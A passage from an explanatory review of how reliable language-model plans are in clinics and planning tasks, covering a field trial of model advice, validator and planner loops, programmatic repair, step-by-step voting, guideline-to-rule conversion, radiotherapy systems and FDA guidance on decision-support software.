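The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the advice helpful. The academic reviewers preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the doctors' own plans. Laboratory results showed that, after the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more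 cases of any of the three.

The academic reviewers and the model had only the written notes, so they could judge whether a plan fitted the recorded symptoms but not whether the record was complete. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

In this study, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. For tests and prescriptions, its recommendations were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that moved it closer. Experienced doctors might choose better, and a newer model might make fewer bad recommendations.

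This study tested the model under clinic conditions but didn't fully deploy it. The model's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would have recovered faster or come to harm. Routine use of language models is already much wider. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that 66% of American doctors use them, and an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a doctor who had used a clinical AI tool. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of language-model support in working clinics. Both judged the quality of care by reviewing records afterwards, the method that favoured the revised plans in Kano.

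## Comparisons of ways to make plans more reliable

The doctors and health workers in those trials had to judge a model's advice themselves. Developers can also build checks into the system so that a plan that breaks a rule never reaches the user. Researchers have tested several such checks since 2023, mostly by comparing a model that has them with the same model used alone.

### Sending errors back to the model

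Kambhampati and colleagues called the basic arrangement LLM-Modulo (LLM stands for large language model). The model proposes a plan, and checking programs called critics test it. If any critic finds a fault, the system combines the reported faults into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes every critic or the attempts run out. For PDDL problems, the validator VAL can be the critic. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where it seldom proposed a plausible plan.

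*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the arrangement on scheduling tasks. One task was to plan a trip through three to ten cities that fit fixed dates and the available flights. GPT-4o planned 3.4% of 1,600 trips correctly on its own and 40.0% with up to ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved less, from 39.4% to 47.0%. Of the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o planned none correctly on its own and six with up to ten rounds.

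These figures compare one attempt with as many as ten, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts instead of the feedback. Fresh attempts solved about as many railway puzzles as revisions did when both had 40,000 tokens.

If the critics work correctly, every plan the system returns obeys the rules they check. For the 60% of trips that GPT-4o could not solve, the user gets no plan instead of a wrong one, which is much safer. But the system may fail to find a plan that exists, and the critics may not check everything that matters. For example, another task is to meet as many friends as possible in a day. Apart from a format check, the only critic for this task checks for clashes of time and place, so it would accept a schedule that needlessly leaves someone out.

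### Letting a planner do the search

A model can also describe the problem in PDDL and leave the search to a conventional planner. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, to write the problem file. If the validator could not read the file or the planner Fast Downward could not solve it, the system sent the error message back to the model, up to five times. For comparison, larger models wrote plans directly, without a planner:

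| System | Mystery Blocksworld | Zenotravel (flying passengers between cities) | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B with planner | 87.3% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 75.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 60.5% | 97.9% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3% | 98.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 64.2% | 42.3% |

Training the small model improved results far more than the error messages did. On a wider test with 13 domains, training raised the planner's success rate on the model's files from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the error messages then raised it only to 80.7%.

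The planner guarantees a valid plan only for the problem in the file, and the file may describe the wrong problem, as in the Sokoban corridors. Jiang and colleagues count a success whenever the planner solves the file, even if the file contains a wrong fact. On the wider test, a stricter measure that compares the plan with one for the correct file was about as high (81.2%), so most of the solvable files were probably right. However, a program had generated the task descriptions from the correct PDDL files, so each description stated every fact the model needed, which ordinary requests and medical records seldom do.

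The error messages can also lead the model to make a wrong correction. In one example, the model leaves out a road between two places, the planner finds no plan, and the model adds the road. The system would also accept an added road that does not exist, because it stops as soon as the planner succeeds.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* leaves less of the translation to the model. An ordinary program reads the descriptions of the software tools and turns each tool's required inputs into preconditions and its outputs into effects, so the model supplies only the goals. The system scored up to 28.9 percentage points higher than a standard agent that chooses one tool call at a time. Its plans record that a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to, so a valid plan could still produce a forecast for the wrong city. A language model checks for such mistakes after each call, which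 is too late if the call has already changed something.

### Repairing faults by program

Sometimes the broken rule shows how to fix the plan. If a robot tries to take milk from a closed fridge, it has to open the fridge first. In *GAVEL*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a program makes such corrections. The program contains the preconditions and effects of nine robot actions. It replays the model's plan, stops at the first violation, and inserts the missing step if the broken rule determines what that step is. It also adds steps to close containers and switch off appliances. Such a step would have turned off the stove that GPT-5.4 left on in the kitchen study. The program sends faults it cannot fix back to the model, which has at most five attempts.

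The researchers compared four versions of the system on 100 simulated household tasks, which needed about 12 actions on average:

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Model calls | Qwen3-8B | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.8% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 |
| With feedback | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| With repair by program | 67.7% | 1 | 76.2% | 1 |
| With repair and feedback | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

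This comparison separates the effect of repair from that of feedback. For the smaller model, repair alone worked better than feedback and needed fewer calls. For the larger model, they worked equally well.

Stronger models also improved. On 100 instructions that each combined two to five tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 38.6% to 99.4%. Both planned in under 20 seconds on average, so they might have done better on their own with more time to reason.

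The language model is still necessary. A program that planned only by comparing the current state with the goal completed 60.2% of 500 such instructions, while GAVEL with Qwen3-8B completed 92.6%. The program failed whenever a task needed an appliance, because a goal such as a clean plate doesn't include the step of running the dishwasher.

GAVEL guarantees that an accepted plan obeys the rules of the nine actions and reaches the goal that a language model extracted from the instruction. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the instruction. Of 38 failures with Qwen3-8B, 21 came from identifying the wrong objects and 5 from plans that the robot could not carry out. The simulation does not model physical limits, such as whether the robot's arm can reach an object.

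### Voting on one step at a time

Another approach splits a long task into single steps and checks each one by repetition. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, handled each move separately. It gave the model the solution method, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. MAKER discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. It repeated the request until one of the remaining answers had appeared three more times than any other. With this system, GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model without tools, made every move correctly.

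To see why this works, let *p* be the chance that one answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree. An answer that wins by *k* votes is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy, requiring a three-vote lead produces a wrong move about once in a million steps, so the model solves the whole puzzle 34% of the time. Requiring a four-vote lead raises the success rate to 99%. GPT-4.1-mini's shorter answers were wrong about once in a thousand, so a three-vote lead was enough. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the cost of very long tasks manageable.

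The formula assumes errors are independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sample steps, GPT-4.1-mini got no step wrong both times, which supports the assumption for this puzzle. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds to settle.

Voting lowers accuracy on steps that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, the answer that wins by three votes is right only 23% of the time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping, one of the puzzles from Apple's experiment. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got most moves right but was wrong more than half the time on a few of them, and taking more votes on those moves only reinforced the same mistake.

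The LEAD method accepts a move at once if all the answers agree. If they disagree, the model writes eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the votes come from these longer sequences. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction that the model detects a few moves later. On the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini never finished with votes on single moves but finished 76% of the time with LEAD. The difficult moves differed between models, so combining votes from several models might also help.

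Neither method guarantees a correct result, since even a unanimous answer can be wrong. Both experiments put the solution method in the prompt, so they show that a system can carry out a very long plan but not that it can find one. If the rules exist in a formal language, a validator can reject illegal moves with much less computation than repeated requests require, but it would not reject a legal move that leads to a dead end.

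### Training on a validator's reports

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, used the validator to train the model rather than to check its final plans. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, starts with examples of correct and faulty plans, with an explanation of each. The model then writes its own plans, including the state after every action. VAL checks each change of state, and the model trains on the reports. They tested the trained model on 100 problems in each of three domains:

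| Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Trained on "valid" or "invalid" | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Trained on detailed reports | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Naming the failed precondition helped most in Mystery Blocksworld, where the words give no clue to the rules.

The trained model received no feedback during the test, so training makes a valid plan more likely but does not guarantee one. More than a third of its Mystery plans were still invalid, and a user without a validator could not tell which. Verma and colleagues suggest adding the trained model to an LLM-Modulo system, where better first drafts should need fewer corrections. Their three domains have simple rules and all come from PlanBench, so the results give little evidence of how the method would work in a hospital.

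### Rules that never reach the validator

A validator checks a plan only against the rules and starting facts it is given. If a hospital's rule file does not say that infectious patients need their own room, a plan that puts an infectious patient in a shared room will pass. Revising plans until they pass does not make up for the missing rule, and neither does training a model on the validator's reports.

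*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) shows how rules can get lost. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, publishes treatment guidelines for England and Wales. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 turn parts of the pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines into if-then rules that a program can run. The model listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer.

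Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text. They judged most of the rules correct and found few invented details. The most common fault was omission, such as leaving out the word "urgent". The rules could also lose the order of steps. One recommendation is to offer a particular CT scan before draining the bile duct, but the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. A validator using the resulting rule would accept a plan that drains the duct first.

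The researchers then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions written by cancer doctors. The program made 76.6% of the correct recommendations (*recall*), and 89.4% of the recommendations it made were correct (*precision*).

These figures depend on both the rules and how well Claude extracted the facts from each description. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing or extra facts. In MedDEx, too, the rule program did far worse when a model supplied the facts. The test could also have missed faulty rules, because the 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules.

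Incomplete records are also dangerous because the program treats any fact not on its list as false. If a record does not mention an allergy, the program treats the patient as having none. Gupta and colleagues say the system is not ready for clinical use and that experts must review the rules. This review is manageable because experts can check 40 rules once and use them for many patients, whereas they would have to check every new plan separately.

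### Radiotherapy with a fixed set of actions

Some radiotherapy systems limit what the language model can do. A radiotherapy plan sets the beams so that the tumour receives enough radiation and nearby organs receive as little as possible. In these systems, specialised software calculates the dose, and the model only helps to adjust the plan.

Jafar, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like AI-based auto-field-in-field whole-brain radiotherapy treatment planning*, restrict the model most. A separate deep-learning model chooses the settings for the planning software. Of 15 plans made this way, 14 were clinically acceptable, and each took about 7 minutes instead of 15. GPT-4o is used only if the doctor wants changes. It turns a spoken comment, such as "The target coverage is poor", into entries on a fixed form, and an ordinary program then looks for better settings. If the program finds none,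 the system returns to the first plan. GPT-4o therefore cannot set a beam itself, but it can misinterpret the comment. The 15 plans don't show how often that happens, because they were made without GPT-4o.

*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) describes a system that gives the model more freedom. If a doctor asks it to spare a particular organ, for example, the model, Qwen3-14B, compares earlier plans for the same patient and proposes changes from a fixed set of commands. The software makes the changes only after the user confirms them.

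General-purpose models often proposed changes that were permitted but too aggressive, or that had little effect. Further training improved Qwen3-14B's proposals, though the test covered only eight plans from a group of 21 patients. A fixed set of commands can block forbidden actions but not poor choices, so the patient's safety still depends on the person who confirms each change. Both studies measured the quality of the plans, not how often a reviewer would catch a bad one. The trial that gave doctors flawed advice from GPT-4o showed that reviewers do miss errors.

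### What a clinical user should require

Together, these experiments suggest what a hospital or doctor should ask for before relying on a plan:

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| A list of the rules that the system checks, which experts have compared with the guideline | A plan that breaks a missing rule passes unnoticed |
| The patient facts behind the plan, with unknown facts marked as unknown | Most errors in the NICE test came from the facts |
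| A replay of the whole final plan by a program, which withholds the plan if any step fails | Correcting one fault can cause another |
| Approval by a clinician who has time to check the plan before anything happens | A permitted action can still be a bad choice |
| Tests of whole plans, using the same version of the system and similar patients | Results vary widely between models and tasks |

In the United States, the main guidance on such software comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised it on 6 January 2026. It mainly explains which decision-support software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the most relevant one, which requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and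 do not rely primarily on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that another criterion excludes software that analyses medical images. Radiotherapy planning depends on scans, so most systems that do it probably fall under the rules for medical devices.

The FDA's guidance covers some of the requirements in the table. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, clinical decision support software should show the relevant facts about the patient, including what is known and unknown. The FDA also warns about automation bias and considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates.

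Lawyers disagree about whether software for time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says it is. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the wording that made this automatic and may have kept one passage by oversight.

The criterion on independent review relies on the clinician to find mistakes. It does not itself require a program to replay the plan or an expert to compare the rules with the guideline. That may work for a single recommendation, such as one drug for one patient. But to find a hidden violation in a plan with 15 bed moves, the clinician would have to work out where every patient is after each move. Hospitals that want a program to replay the plan will have to ask the supplier for one.
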